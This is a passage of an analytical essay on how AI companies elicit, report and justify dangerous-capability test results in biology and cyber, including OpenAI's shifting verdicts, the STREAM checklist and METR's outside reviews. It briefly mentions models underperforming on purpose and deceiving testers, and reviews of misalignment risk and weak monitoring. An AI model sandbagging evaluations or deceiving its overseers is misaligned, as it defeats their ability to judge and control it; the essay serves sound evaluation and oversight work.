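The table records only what companies disclosed, and a company may have done more than it wrote down. Stein-Perlman had heard that Google DeepMind allowed at least ten attempts at its hacking challenges, though the model card did not mention it. In an earlier post, *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, he had ranked Google DeepMind's testing practices first in 2024, slightly ahead of OpenAI's and Anthropic's and far ahead of Meta's. He endorsed this ranking only weakly, partly because outsiders could not see much of the elicitation. A blank entry for Google DeepMind therefore does little to show whether its cyber scores were too low, but readers had no grounds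 for ruling that out.

Gaps in reporting extended beyond elicitation. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports with a proposed reporting standard and also called for more transparency.

### How much effort is enough

No company can try every way of testing a model. Thirty attempts cost about thirty times as much as one, and every new set of tools takes engineers' time. So Anthropic's policy calls for only the extra training and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could afford. Stein-Perlman accepted that better elicitation would cost companies more than explaining their results, which he thought should be easy. Adler suggested that companies unable to test specially trained versions of their models could make smaller improvements first.

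Security concerns also constrain testing. Google DeepMind did not allow internet access during its hacking challenges for this reason, and it later left out two of the seven RE-Bench tasks because they required internet access. These precautions are reasonable, but attackers can use the internet, so the company should allow for the difference when it interprets the scores.

The right amount of effort also depends on the attacker. The AI Security Institute points out that attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and access to computing power. An amateur may type a question and accept the first answer, while a government team could build something like Project Zero's system, so a single score can't describe what the model offers both. The institute also warns that elicitation is "part science, part craft", and that methods often work for one model or task but not another. A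 company can therefore follow a sensible checklist and still miss a large improvement.

The reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's very high marks on the grounds that existing tests already make models look more useful than they are, and thought weak elicitation matters less for the same reason. This may be right for long projects such as making a weapon. But a company can't assume that the two errors cancel out, because the error from weak elicitation depends on how it ran the test, while the overstatement depends on how far the test differs from the real task. The reader's argument is weaker for hacking, where some attacks are short and software can confirm success.

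### Disclosure in 2026

By mid-2026 the leading companies were disclosing more. The Future of Life Institute reviewed nine companies using material published up to early June. Google DeepMind now described a system for its hacking tests that made the model think in several stages and gave it command-line tools on Linux and Windows. For RE-Bench it used METR's software almost unchanged, which makes its scores easier to compare with METR's than Anthropic's earlier scores were. The institute's summary still did not list a helpful-only model among Google DeepMind's methods.

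Meta had changed its approach the most. When it tested its Muse Spark model on Cybench, the public set of hacking challenges, it let the model install extra software and reported results for between 1 and 30 attempts. Publishing the whole range is better than choosing one number because readers can see whether further attempts still help. Meta also tested a helpful-only version in biology and chemistry.

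OpenAI reported 12 attempts at hacking challenges for GPT-5.5 and gave outside testers versions that refused less often. Anthropic reported the single-attempt success rate of Claude Opus 4.7 on Cybench, averaged over ten trials. That rate was 96%, so more attempts could hardly have changed the result. xAI mentioned only that it had tested models without safeguards, and DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and Mistral disclosed nothing about any efforts to draw out their models' full capabilities.

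Testers had also begun to check whether models underperform on purpose, which more tools or attempts might not reveal. Google DeepMind ran automated checks for this in every risk area. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to minimise both weak elicitation and deception by the model during tests. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods and match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model.

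The code lists extra training among its examples of such methods, but the institute's 2026 comparison mentions no company that trained a model specifically for a dangerous task. Testing with this kind of training matters more when a company has tried to remove an ability, because ordinary tests can't show how easily someone with access to the model's weights could train the ability back. Anthropic, for example, experimented with reducing the cyber capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7 during training.

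## Verdicts that stayed the same while scores rose

Between September 2024 and April 2025, OpenAI's new models mostly did better on biology tests than their predecessors. Each time, OpenAI concluded that the new model could not help novices enough to reach the High threshold. Critics found this pattern suspicious, because a large enough rise in scores should change a verdict that is based on them. If the verdict never changes, the company may be deciding on other grounds.

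An unchanged verdict alongside rising scores doesn't alone prove that the verdict depended on something other than the scores. Suppose a bank says it lends according to credit scores but turns down the same customer at 550, 650 and 750. It may require a score of 800, or it may have another reason to refuse. To find out, the customer would have to ask what score would be enough and check whether the bank's explanation fits its earlier refusals.

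### Righetti's reading of the o1-preview tests

Luca Righetti made an early version of this criticism in late 2024, in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o Low for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then rated o1-preview Medium because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. That verdict had changed with the evidence, but OpenAI (2024) also concluded in the o1-preview system card that novices could not create such a threat, because this takes "hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

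OpenAI was developing laboratory tests with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but released o1-preview before they were ready and used three multiple-choice tests in their place. Righetti asked whether each multiple-choice test was clearly easier than helping a novice in a laboratory, and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. A test supports the verdict only if both answers are yes, because a model could fail a very hard test and still be useful to a novice.

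| Test | Clearly easier than helping a novice? | o1-preview | Experts | Clear failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Yes | 81% | About 79%, with the internet | No |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Perhaps, but the questions were secret | 69% | Not reported | Unclear |
| Planning cloning experiments | No | 39% | 60% | Below experts, but without their software |

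None of the three met both conditions. The only clear gap between the model and experts was on the cloning test, which was designed to measure help with professional research and had little to do with hands-on work. That gap was also uncertain, because OpenAI used 33 cloning questions, and 13 correct answers are compatible with a true success rate from about 23% to 58%. Righetti noticed that four of the five model versions in OpenAI's chart, including GPT-4o, had identical scores, and wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement.

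Righetti also suspected that o1-preview would have done better with the DNA software that experts use. He acknowledged that the US AI Safety Institute tried this a month after OpenAI's report and found no clear effect on the cloning test. There was more support for his other suggestion, that a novice working with the model might beat the model alone. OpenAI had earlier found that novices scored 20–30% on long written questions about biological threats with only the internet, and 50–70% with GPT-4o. Experts with the internet scored 30–50%. GPT-4o alone later scored about 0%, though OpenAI may have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests.

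Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether o1-preview met the definition of High, and he doubted that OpenAI could tell either. He respected the company for publishing enough to let him check.

OpenAI's explanation also conflicted with its description of the tests. If novices fail because they lack manual skills that no model can replace, no score on a question test could have changed the verdict. But OpenAI described the tests on procedures and cloning as an early indicator of success at laboratory tasks, in which case a score of 81% should have counted against the verdict. Another result in the same card also pointed against it. When biologists compared o1-preview's answers with those of human experts, 74% of the time they judged the model's easier to carry out in a laboratory, though they only read the answers and did not try them.

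OpenAI's verdict now looks more plausible than it did on the evidence Righetti had. In January 2025, the o3-mini card reported results on a harder, written version of OpenAI's test on procedures. On this version, o3-mini scored 23% and o1-preview did about as well, while the median scientist with a PhD scored 42%. So o1-preview had matched experts mainly when it could choose from a list of answers.

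### From "cannot replace" to "on the cusp"

OpenAI repeated three tests often enough that its verdicts can be compared with its scores. For each model, the table gives the best score OpenAI published in the text of its cards, or a dash if it published none.

| Model and date | Biology verdict | Virology troubleshooting (average expert 40%) | Correcting procedures in writing (median expert 42%) | Tacit knowledge (80th-percentile expert 63%) |
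|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Low | 41% | – | 67% |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | Medium, lab skills models "cannot replace" | – | Similar to o3-mini | 69% |
| o1, December 2024 | Medium | 59% | Similar to o3-mini | – |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | Medium, lab skills models "cannot yet replace" | 53% | 23% | 68% |
| Deep research, February 2025 | Medium, "on the cusp" of High | 62% | 28% | 72% |
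| o3, April 2025 | Below High, "on the cusp" | Above 40% | Above 42% | Between 63% and 80% |

OpenAI changed its reasoning before it changed its verdict. In January 2025, it added the word "yet" to its sentence about laboratory skills. In the deep research card of 25 February, it dropped that sentence and wrote that several biology tests indicated its models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices", and that it expected them to cross the threshold in the near future. In April, it repeated the passage for o3 and o4-mini, citing the deep research card.

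The changes in OpenAI's wording don't match the changes in scores. OpenAI went from saying its models lacked laboratory skills to placing them at the edge of the threshold when deep research scored only 5 points higher than o3-mini on procedures, 4 points higher than o3-mini on tacit knowledge, and 3 points higher than o1 on virology. With o3, the procedures score then rose from 28% to above the expert median, at least for the helpful-only version with internet access, but OpenAI kept the same wording.

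OpenAI may have relied on evidence other than these scores. Biosecurity specialists found deep research much better than o1 at connecting knowledge from different sources, but a separate group thought the average novice would not be "fully enabled" to create a biological threat. The second group's view is a weak reason for a verdict below High, because the threshold required meaningful help, which falls well short of fully enabling someone, and a few unusually able novices could be enough to cause a disaster.

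Scores on the tacit knowledge test barely changed from GPT-4o to deep research, and small differences between cards are unreliable. In January, OpenAI wrote that o3-mini had outperformed every other model on this test with 68%, although it had published 69% for o1-preview in September. It had presumably changed the questions or the scoring. Critics therefore have a better case with the virology questions, where the best score rose by 21 points. These questions were private, so the models could not have improved by finding the answers online.

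Readers also had fewer results to compare as the models approached the threshold. OpenAI listed ten kinds of chemical and biological test for o3-mini, six for deep research and four for o3 and o4-mini. Ho and Berg noticed that the biology section for o3 was much shorter than those for o1 and o3-mini. One of the dropped tests was BioLP-Bench, on which o3-mini had already matched experts. OpenAI considered it contaminated because its questions were public. That is a reasonable ground for dropping a test, but OpenAI did not explain the omission in the o3 card.

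A company can also have a worrying result reviewed and lowered, and leave its verdict unchanged. Ten specialists in radiological and nuclear weapons, which belonged to the same risk category as biology at the time, held 123 conversations with a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had no safety training. They rated 61 Low, 54 Medium and 8 High. Other experts then reviewed the eight High ratings and lowered all of them. Checking alarming results is reasonable, but OpenAI did not mention a similar review of the 115 lower ratings. If only the High ratings were reviewed, the review could not have caught conversations that were rated too low.

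### The scale changed in April 2025

OpenAI revised its framework on 15 April 2025, the day before it published the o3 verdict. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company had stopped distinguishing Low from Medium and kept only High and Critical. A model could then go from barely useful to almost High without its published grade changing. Readers had only the phrase "on the cusp" to judge how close o3 was to High.

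The new definition of High set the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring a model's help. This should have made the threshold easier to reach, because everything AI had added since then now counted. But none of the four biology tests for o3 compared novices using the model with novices using 2021 tools, so readers couldn't see how OpenAI had applied the baseline.

The consequences of a High verdict changed too. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing High models with appropriate safeguards, whereas it had previously refused to release anything above Medium. The difference was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. Still, the new requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk left more room for judgement, so a High verdict probably restricted the company less. OpenAI gave its first High verdict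 in biology three months later. The change may have contributed, but the timing doesn't prove it, because OpenAI's products had also changed.

In the revised framework, OpenAI wrote that its evaluations had shown even its most advanced models, without safeguards, "aren't yet capable enough to pose severe risks". This claim to have ruled out the danger needed much better evidence than the claim that the models were close to the threshold.

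### Anthropic's retired test

According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic kept all its models at ASL-2 until it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025. Stein-Perlman pointed out in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* that Anthropic reported LAB-Bench results for the Claude 4 models without repeating its earlier judgement that the test could no longer rule out danger.

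Anthropic may have had a good reason to publish the LAB-Bench results, since they let readers follow progress from one model to the next even if they can't rule out danger. But it should then have told readers to ignore them when judging the verdict. Without LAB-Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below Anthropic's stated thresholds on only three tests, and on one of those it scored at least as high as Opus 4.

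Anthropic also argued repeatedly that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. If Opus 4 had been exactly at the threshold, any weaker model would have been below it, but Anthropic did not know where the threshold was relative to Opus 4. For example, if Opus 4 is at 70 and Sonnet 4 at 60 on an invented scale of skill, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 90, there is a 50% chance that Opus 4 is over it and a 25% chance that Sonnet 4 is. Sonnet 4's lower skill halves the chance, but evidence that leaves a 25% chance of being over the threshold is far from the "strong evidence" of safety that Anthropic's policy required.

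Comparing a model with its predecessor has a similar weakness. If each of five successive models is 10% more helpful than the last, a company can truthfully call every improvement small, yet the fifth is about 60% more helpful than the original model. Such comparisons are safe only if the company also checks its models against a fixed reference point from time to time.

### When a verdict may rightly stay fixed

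A company can reasonably keep its verdict as scores rise, because the threshold may still be far above them. To show this, a system card would have to give a pass mark and show that the model is far below it, even after allowing for better elicitation. Anthropic once made such an allowance. Righetti recalled that Claude 3 triggered none of Anthropic's hard tests for these weapons, but that the company estimated a 30% chance that it would trigger at least one within three months.

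OpenAI might have defended its o1-preview verdict by saying the model was far below the threshold, though it never stated the distance. That defence was no longer available after February 2025, when OpenAI said its models were on the cusp of the threshold.

A company also has a good reason to keep its verdict if the model still fails a harder test. The card should then name the test, show that the model fails it under good conditions, and explain why a dangerous model would pass. The company should also commit to reconsidering the verdict when a model passes. Otherwise it can keep the same verdict indefinitely by replacing each test with a harder one.

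The written test on laboratory procedures came close to meeting these conditions for o3-mini and deep research. Correcting an obvious error in a common procedure is probably easier than coaching a beginner through making a virus, and both models scored well below the median expert. OpenAI could have made a decent case for its verdicts on this basis, but it didn't. It would also have had to explain what changed with o3, whose strongest version passed the median expert's score but not the experts' consensus score.

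Its cyber verdict on the same model was better supported because it cited a practice network that o3 could not break into without being given part of the attack code. If a later model had broken in without that help, readers would have known that this reason no longer held.

The objection is therefore stronger against o3 than against the earlier models. For the models from o1-preview to deep research, at least one relevant test result was compatible with a below-threshold verdict, though OpenAI did not say it relied on that result. The published results for o3 did not show that it was far from the threshold, or that it failed any task a dangerous model would have to pass. This makes it hard to believe that OpenAI based its verdict on the published scores, though it doesn't show that o3 was dangerous.

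### Four companies change their verdicts

Anthropic moved first, in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. Within three months, three other companies had also changed their position on biology, as Stein-Perlman recorded in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*:

| Company | Previous model, which it said lacked dangerous capabilities | First model it said might have them | Date of the change |
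|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 |
| OpenAI | o3-pro | ChatGPT agent | July 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 |
| xAI | – | Grok 4 | August 2025 |

Some of these changes were larger than others. Google DeepMind later placed Gemini 3 Pro below its critical level, though it added safeguards as a precaution. xAI changed its position without a new model. It released Grok 4 in July and announced only in August that the model had dangerous capabilities and needed safeguards.

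OpenAI had publicly signaled its change in June, when its head of safety systems told Axios that he expected some successors of o3 to reach High. The o1-preview card had described laboratory tests as in development nine months earlier, and the company was still investing in laboratory studies with novices in June, according to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*. OpenAI decided to build safeguards without waiting for their results.

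As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in July, without proof that it was dangerous. One OpenAI employee said releasing the agent without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible", Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI gave the same explanation a month later, in *GPT-5*, for treating the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High.

### Whether the change supports the critics

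Critics argued that the evidence did not rule out danger, while OpenAI argued that its models were close to the threshold but below it. Both can be right, because tests this imprecise can hardly rule out danger in a model close to the threshold.

The change gives the critics' argument considerable support. Stein-Perlman's *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards* (2025) describes ChatGPT agent as performing similarly to earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests. If so, the main difference between April and July was how OpenAI treated its uncertainty. It declared o3 below High in April without ruling out the dangerous ability, then declared ChatGPT agent High in July without confirming that the agent had it. OpenAI would probably have declared o3 High too if it had applied July's standard in April.

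Verdicts also differed between companies when their models were similar. Ho and Berg considered OpenAI's o4-mini broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but OpenAI declared o4-mini below its threshold in April, while Anthropic could not rule out in May that Opus 4 had reached its own. They added that nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial, so the two models may have differed in ways that matter for biology. Even so, the verdicts probably differed more because of the companies' standards than because of the models.

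OpenAI can reasonably reply that it predicted in February that its models would soon cross the threshold, and that it changed its verdict within five months. ChatGPT agent could also do more than its test scores showed, since it could use a terminal and connect to people's other accounts and files. Although o3 and o4-mini were not rated High in April, OpenAI reported "significant mitigations" for both, so the practical difference between the two verdicts was smaller than the labels suggest.

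None of this shows that the earlier models were dangerous. A precautionary verdict is a decision about how to act under uncertainty, and the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models later found no clear benefit to novices. Ho and Berg did not find the evidence of danger strong but still considered Anthropic's step "largely justified". By that reasoning, a company could add protections without waiting for a higher score, as long as it admitted that its existing scores could not rule out the danger.

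Another possible explanation is that companies changed their verdicts when their safeguards were ready. OpenAI wrote in February and again in April that it was intensifying its investment in safeguards, and once these existed, a High verdict no longer meant a long delay. Nothing OpenAI has published shows that it waited for this reason. If it did, the policy may have been sensible, but the earlier verdicts would have reflected the company's preparations as well as its models.

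The same problem could arise at the next threshold. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 as High in biology, and the model's system card still includes the virology, procedures and tacit knowledge tests. These tests show little about whether a model is Critical in biology, meaning it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole production process without human intervention. A more relevant test, World-Class Bio, covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68% on it, about nine percentage points more than GPT-5.5, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. To avoid a repeat of the dispute over o3, OpenAI could publish, before it tests its next model, what result on such a test would make it doubt that the model is below Critical.

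## What outsiders can and cannot check

Even if a company fixes its pass mark in advance, readers have to trust the score it publishes. In 2025 the companies chose and ran their own tests and decided what to report. Ho and Berg wrote that outsiders could do "little more than take what the labs say on trust", even with the companies that had disclosed the most. They did not accuse anyone of inventing scores. A reader who suspects an honest mistake, such as a faulty marking program or a misleading comparison, also often has no way to find it.

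### A checklist for test results

Clinical medicine has dealt with a similar problem through reporting checklists, which list what researchers must disclose about a drug trial. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for AI companies' chemical and biological question tests, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and the companies themselves. It has six parts:

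| Part | What a report should include, for example |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The danger the test bears on, the results that would rule it in or out, a sample question |
| Construction and marking | The number of questions, the scoring method, how far the markers agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards switched on, the methods used to get its best performance |
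| Performance | The average or best score, the margin of error, the number of runs |
| Comparison | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or why there is no human comparison |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have refuted it, any notable disagreement about it |

STREAM has 28 items, but some are alternatives. For example, a company describes either its human markers or its marking program. If each set of alternatives counts as one item, there are 23. A report partly meets an item if it gives a specified minimum of information, and fully meets it if it also gives most of the further details.

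The checklist measures how well a company reports a test, not how good the test is. A company could get full marks for describing a useless test, although the description would let readers see that it was useless.

### How three reports scored

In October 2025, Tom Reed, Tegan McCaslin and Luca Righetti published *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, which applied the checklist to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately and all three then settled any differences. They invited the companies to dispute the results before publication.

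| Report | Test | Items at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | Correcting laboratory procedures | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Long written questions on biological threats | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench, its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions and WMDP, its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The totals differ because some items don't apply to every test. Even the best-reported tests met only about half of the items that applied to them.

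Together, the companies' reports met many more of the 23 items than any single report did. At least one report partly met each of 16 items, and at least one fully met each of eight. On the virology questions, for example, Google DeepMind gave margins of error but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no labelled margins of error.

None of the three reports met the other seven items. The most important were a sample question, a full account of elicitation and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the conclusion. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether Anthropic's 33 weapons knowledge questions asked for simple facts or for planning and judgement.

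Google DeepMind's chart for Gemini 2.5 Pro left out human scores, an omission that can mislead readers. When Reed and colleagues added published human scores, they found that the model beat experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The comparison is rough because the virologists had taken a harder version of their test than the model did, but it is still more informative than Google's chart.

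The other example is the Virology Capabilities Test. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%. When SecureBio tested the two models in its harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology than o1, but the easier version may no longer have been hard enough to show a difference. SecureBio's recommended format came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not using it. But OpenAI could have warned readers that the format affects scores, as it did when it changed the test on laboratory procedures.

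The study is limited as evidence about the companies because it covers three reports from one spring, all from companies that disclosed more than most, and leaves out cyber tests, trials with human participants and probing by experts. All three authors had helped to write the standard they were applying, and Righetti had already criticised OpenAI's biology tests. However, they published their reasons for each score, so readers who distrust them can check the scoring. A more basic problem is that the study weights every item equally. Failing to report the number of questions lowers a company's score as much as failing to say what would have changed its conclusion, though the second omission matters far more to a verdict.

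### What outside evaluators leave out

Outside evaluators also disclose too little, particularly about themselves. *Audit Cards* scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025 on nine aspects of reporting, from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive information). Thirteen of the reports came from AI developers and seven from METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception) and the British and American government institutes.

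The outside evaluators averaged about 1.0 and the developers about 0.8, so outsiders were only slightly more forthcoming. Scores were lowest for what the paper calls integrity, meaning how a company chose and paid the evaluators and whether they had conflicts of interest. The average was 0.15, and all seven outside reports scored zero. Only three of the 20 reports gave any such information, mostly about people who had supplied human comparison scores. Only seven of the 20 stated what access or resources the evaluators had.

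These omissions matter because the evaluators depend on the companies. Experts interviewed for the paper pointed out that access to unreleased models is voluntary, and that people mostly judge evaluators by reputation. An evaluator who wants to test the next model therefore has a reason not to annoy its developer. The paper does not show that anyone softened a finding for this reason, but readers can't assess the risk without knowing the terms of the work.

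### Testing a model and reviewing a verdict

In Summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute reported that none of the seven companies in its Index had commissioned an independent review of its own dangerous-capability tests. In such a review, outside experts would check that the company ran its tests properly and reported them accurately, and judge whether the tests were good enough and whether the company interpreted the results correctly.

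Critiquing a developer's evidence is different from outside testing, in which outsiders run their own tests on a model. If a security firm finds that a model solves 40% of the firm's hacking challenges, that is new evidence about the model, but it does not show whether the developer's own score of 59% is accurate, or whether that score is low enough to justify a below-threshold verdict.

The American and British institutes tested o3's biological and cyber capabilities before release, and Pattern Labs also tested its hacking. Anthropic gave both institutes access to Claude Opus 4 for tests that covered the same fields. Google DeepMind mentioned outside testers for weapons risks but did not name them or describe what they did.

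Unlike Anthropic and Google DeepMind, OpenAI answered the Index's questions about its terms for outside testers. According to its survey response, testers worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release testing. OpenAI agreed on excerpts for its system card with the testers but had the final say over what went in. The longest continuous access lasted two to three weeks. Testers had usage limits, though higher ones than ordinary customers. At least one tester received a helpful-only version of the model. OpenAI paid some consultants, but payment did not depend on what they found.

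Requiring testers to get approval before they publish is partly reasonable, because a company can't let them describe an unreleased product freely, and a tester might want to publish something that would help an attacker. But readers then can't tell whether a tester found nothing worrying or found something and wasn't allowed to report it. OpenAI let testers publish freely about tests they ran on the released model, but that model has its safeguards on, so testers may be unable to repeat the most important results.

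By 2026 at least one biology tester was publishing its own reports. SecureBio tested two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April that year, with OpenAI's filter for biological content switched off, and reported that the model exceeded all expert human scores on its question tests. A week is enough to run prepared tests but leaves little time to improve the elicitation or investigate a strange result.

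### Details that could help an attacker

The main defence of thin reporting is that the missing details are dangerous. Ho and Berg accept part of this. A company might publish test results to inform the public, guide its own decisions or alert policymakers, and these readers don't all need the same details. But Ho and Berg doubt that danger explains every omission, because the reports also leave out facts that seem harmless, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's planning trial, the elicitation methods and whether the people who probed OpenAI's models were experts.

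The omitted details can be sorted by whether an attacker could plausibly use them:

| Detail | Could it help an attacker? |
|---|---|
| Full questions and marking guides about making a weapon | Yes, a marking guide could double as instructions |
| Which dangerous steps the model helps with most | Yes, it shows where the model is worth using |
| Exact prompts or training data that drew out dangerous answers | Yes, an attacker could copy them |
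| The number of attempts and the general kinds of tools | Hardly, since anyone can try again or add a search engine |
| The range of possible scores and the number of questions | No |
| Human experts' scores and qualifications | No |
| Whether the people probing the model were specialists | No, and a company can withhold their names |

Some details of elicitation fall on each side of this division. Ho and Berg treat disclosing them as mostly harmless, while Reed and colleagues think that some might help attackers or be commercially valuable. Both can be right, because a company can state how many attempts it allowed at each hacking challenge without revealing its prompts.

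The companies' own reports are good evidence against the broad version of the defence. If Anthropic can publish the number of attempts at its hacking challenges, Google DeepMind can probably do the same safely. The US government's report on o1, US AISI (2024), also has sections on how its testers built their hacking agent, how many times the agent attempted each task and how they dealt with uncertainty.

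The defence is weakest for public tests such as LAB-Bench and WMDP. Anyone can read the papers that introduced them to find out how many questions they contain and, for LAB-Bench, how well people do. Google DeepMind relied mostly on such tests and still met at most 5 of 19 items for any of them.

When details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the company show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and include that body's statement in its report. A report that does this can still get credit under STREAM. Companies can also publish a sample question with the name of the virus removed, as OpenAI did in an earlier biology study. One question reveals little of a secret test, and seeing it is unlikely to raise future models' scores much.

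### The incentive to under-report

Ho and Berg argue that companies have a reason to test or report too little, because an alarming result brings extra safeguards and delay. They would place more trust in tests by outsiders such as the UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio and RAND. McCaslin and colleagues point to other industries in which companies misled the public about safety. Volkswagen manipulated its emissions tests, and the drug company Merck obscured evidence about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx.

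These cases show what strong incentives can lead to, but they are a poor guide to what happened in 2025. Volkswagen and Merck concealed evidence, while AI companies' critics have mostly complained about gaps that anyone can see. Anthropic and OpenAI also announced that some of their models might be dangerous, to their own considerable disadvantage. An incentive to under-report is more likely to influence small choices, such as ending a test once the score looks reassuring or leaving out an unfavorable comparison. Readers can't detect such choices from a published score, and the people making them may not notice the bias.

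Disclosure also has drawbacks. Staff write these reports quickly, close to a release, and every extra detail takes time to check and gives critics something to attack. Some details also help competitors. But stating the number of questions takes one sentence, while recruiting experts for a fair human comparison may take months. Because companies have an incentive to under-report, an omission justifies more suspicion when the missing information would have been easy and harmless to provide than when it would have been difficult or dangerous.

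How suspicious readers should be also depends on what other companies do. In an invented example, half of all companies elicit their models' abilities carefully and half carelessly, and 10% of the careless ones describe their methods in detail. The table shows what a reader should conclude about a company that gives no description:

| Share of careful companies that describe their methods | Chance that a silent company was careless |
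|---|---|
| 20% | 53% |
| 80% | 82% |

Outsiders can infer almost nothing from a company's silence about its methods when hardly any company describes them, but they can treat that silence as a warning once most careful companies do. This is a practical argument for a shared checklist.

### What access adds

Reviewers with inside access can check some of what readers of a public report can't. The best recent examples concern dangers other than biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues at length that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

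The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited and less because of the safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. OpenAI's biology verdict on o3 may be similar.

The reviewers read an internal version of the report. It included examples that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful outsider with only the public text would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

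Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They based it only on the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's argument was coherent, but not whether the underlying records matched it. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's arguments about the automation of research. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR got much more material for its next review, including a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. In that review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's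 early-warning threshold. A disagreement about a verdict, like this one, is harder for anyone to establish from a public summary.

Giving reviewers more access does not necessarily give the public more evidence. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers. That reason is commercial rather than a concern about attackers, though faster progress by rivals could also raise risks. METR had negotiated the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its conclusions depended on them. Readers still cannot check the redacted evidence themselves, but they know where the gaps are and can rely on METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's alone.

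### Reviews in biology and cybersecurity

The closest equivalent in biology and cybersecurity came soon after the Summer 2025 Index. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone could download. Because attackers could train such models further, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained one to be as capable as possible at biological threats and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). The training was expensive, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

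METR (2025), one of the reviewers, saw an early draft of the paper, a detailed description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, the model OpenAI had used to try out the method. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI counted nine as adopted and METR counted eight, presumably because METR considered one of the urgent ones only partly addressed.

METR recommended extra checks on the test about faulty laboratory procedures because it was the only one of four biology tests on which METR considered o3 to be below the experts. This led OpenAI to fix the test, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance, and to retest all the models. Readers of the published scores could hardly have made this correction themselves. Because the error had made the models look more capable than they were, the case also shows that an independent review does not always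 count against a company's verdict.

The partly addressed recommendation was that OpenAI publish clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it decided through a holistic process. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not disclose them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. METR was working under a non-disclosure agreement and could have seen dangerous details without making them public, so the risk of helping attackers is a poor explanation for keeping the thresholds from METR.

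OpenAI also had to approve METR's account of the review, and required one material change. METR had compared the published paper with the earlier draft when it discussed how OpenAI responded to the request for clear criteria. OpenAI considered drafts confidential and had METR remove the comparison. METR disclosed the removal and wrote that its conclusions had not changed. Readers therefore cannot see the comparison, which concerned how OpenAI reaches its verdicts.

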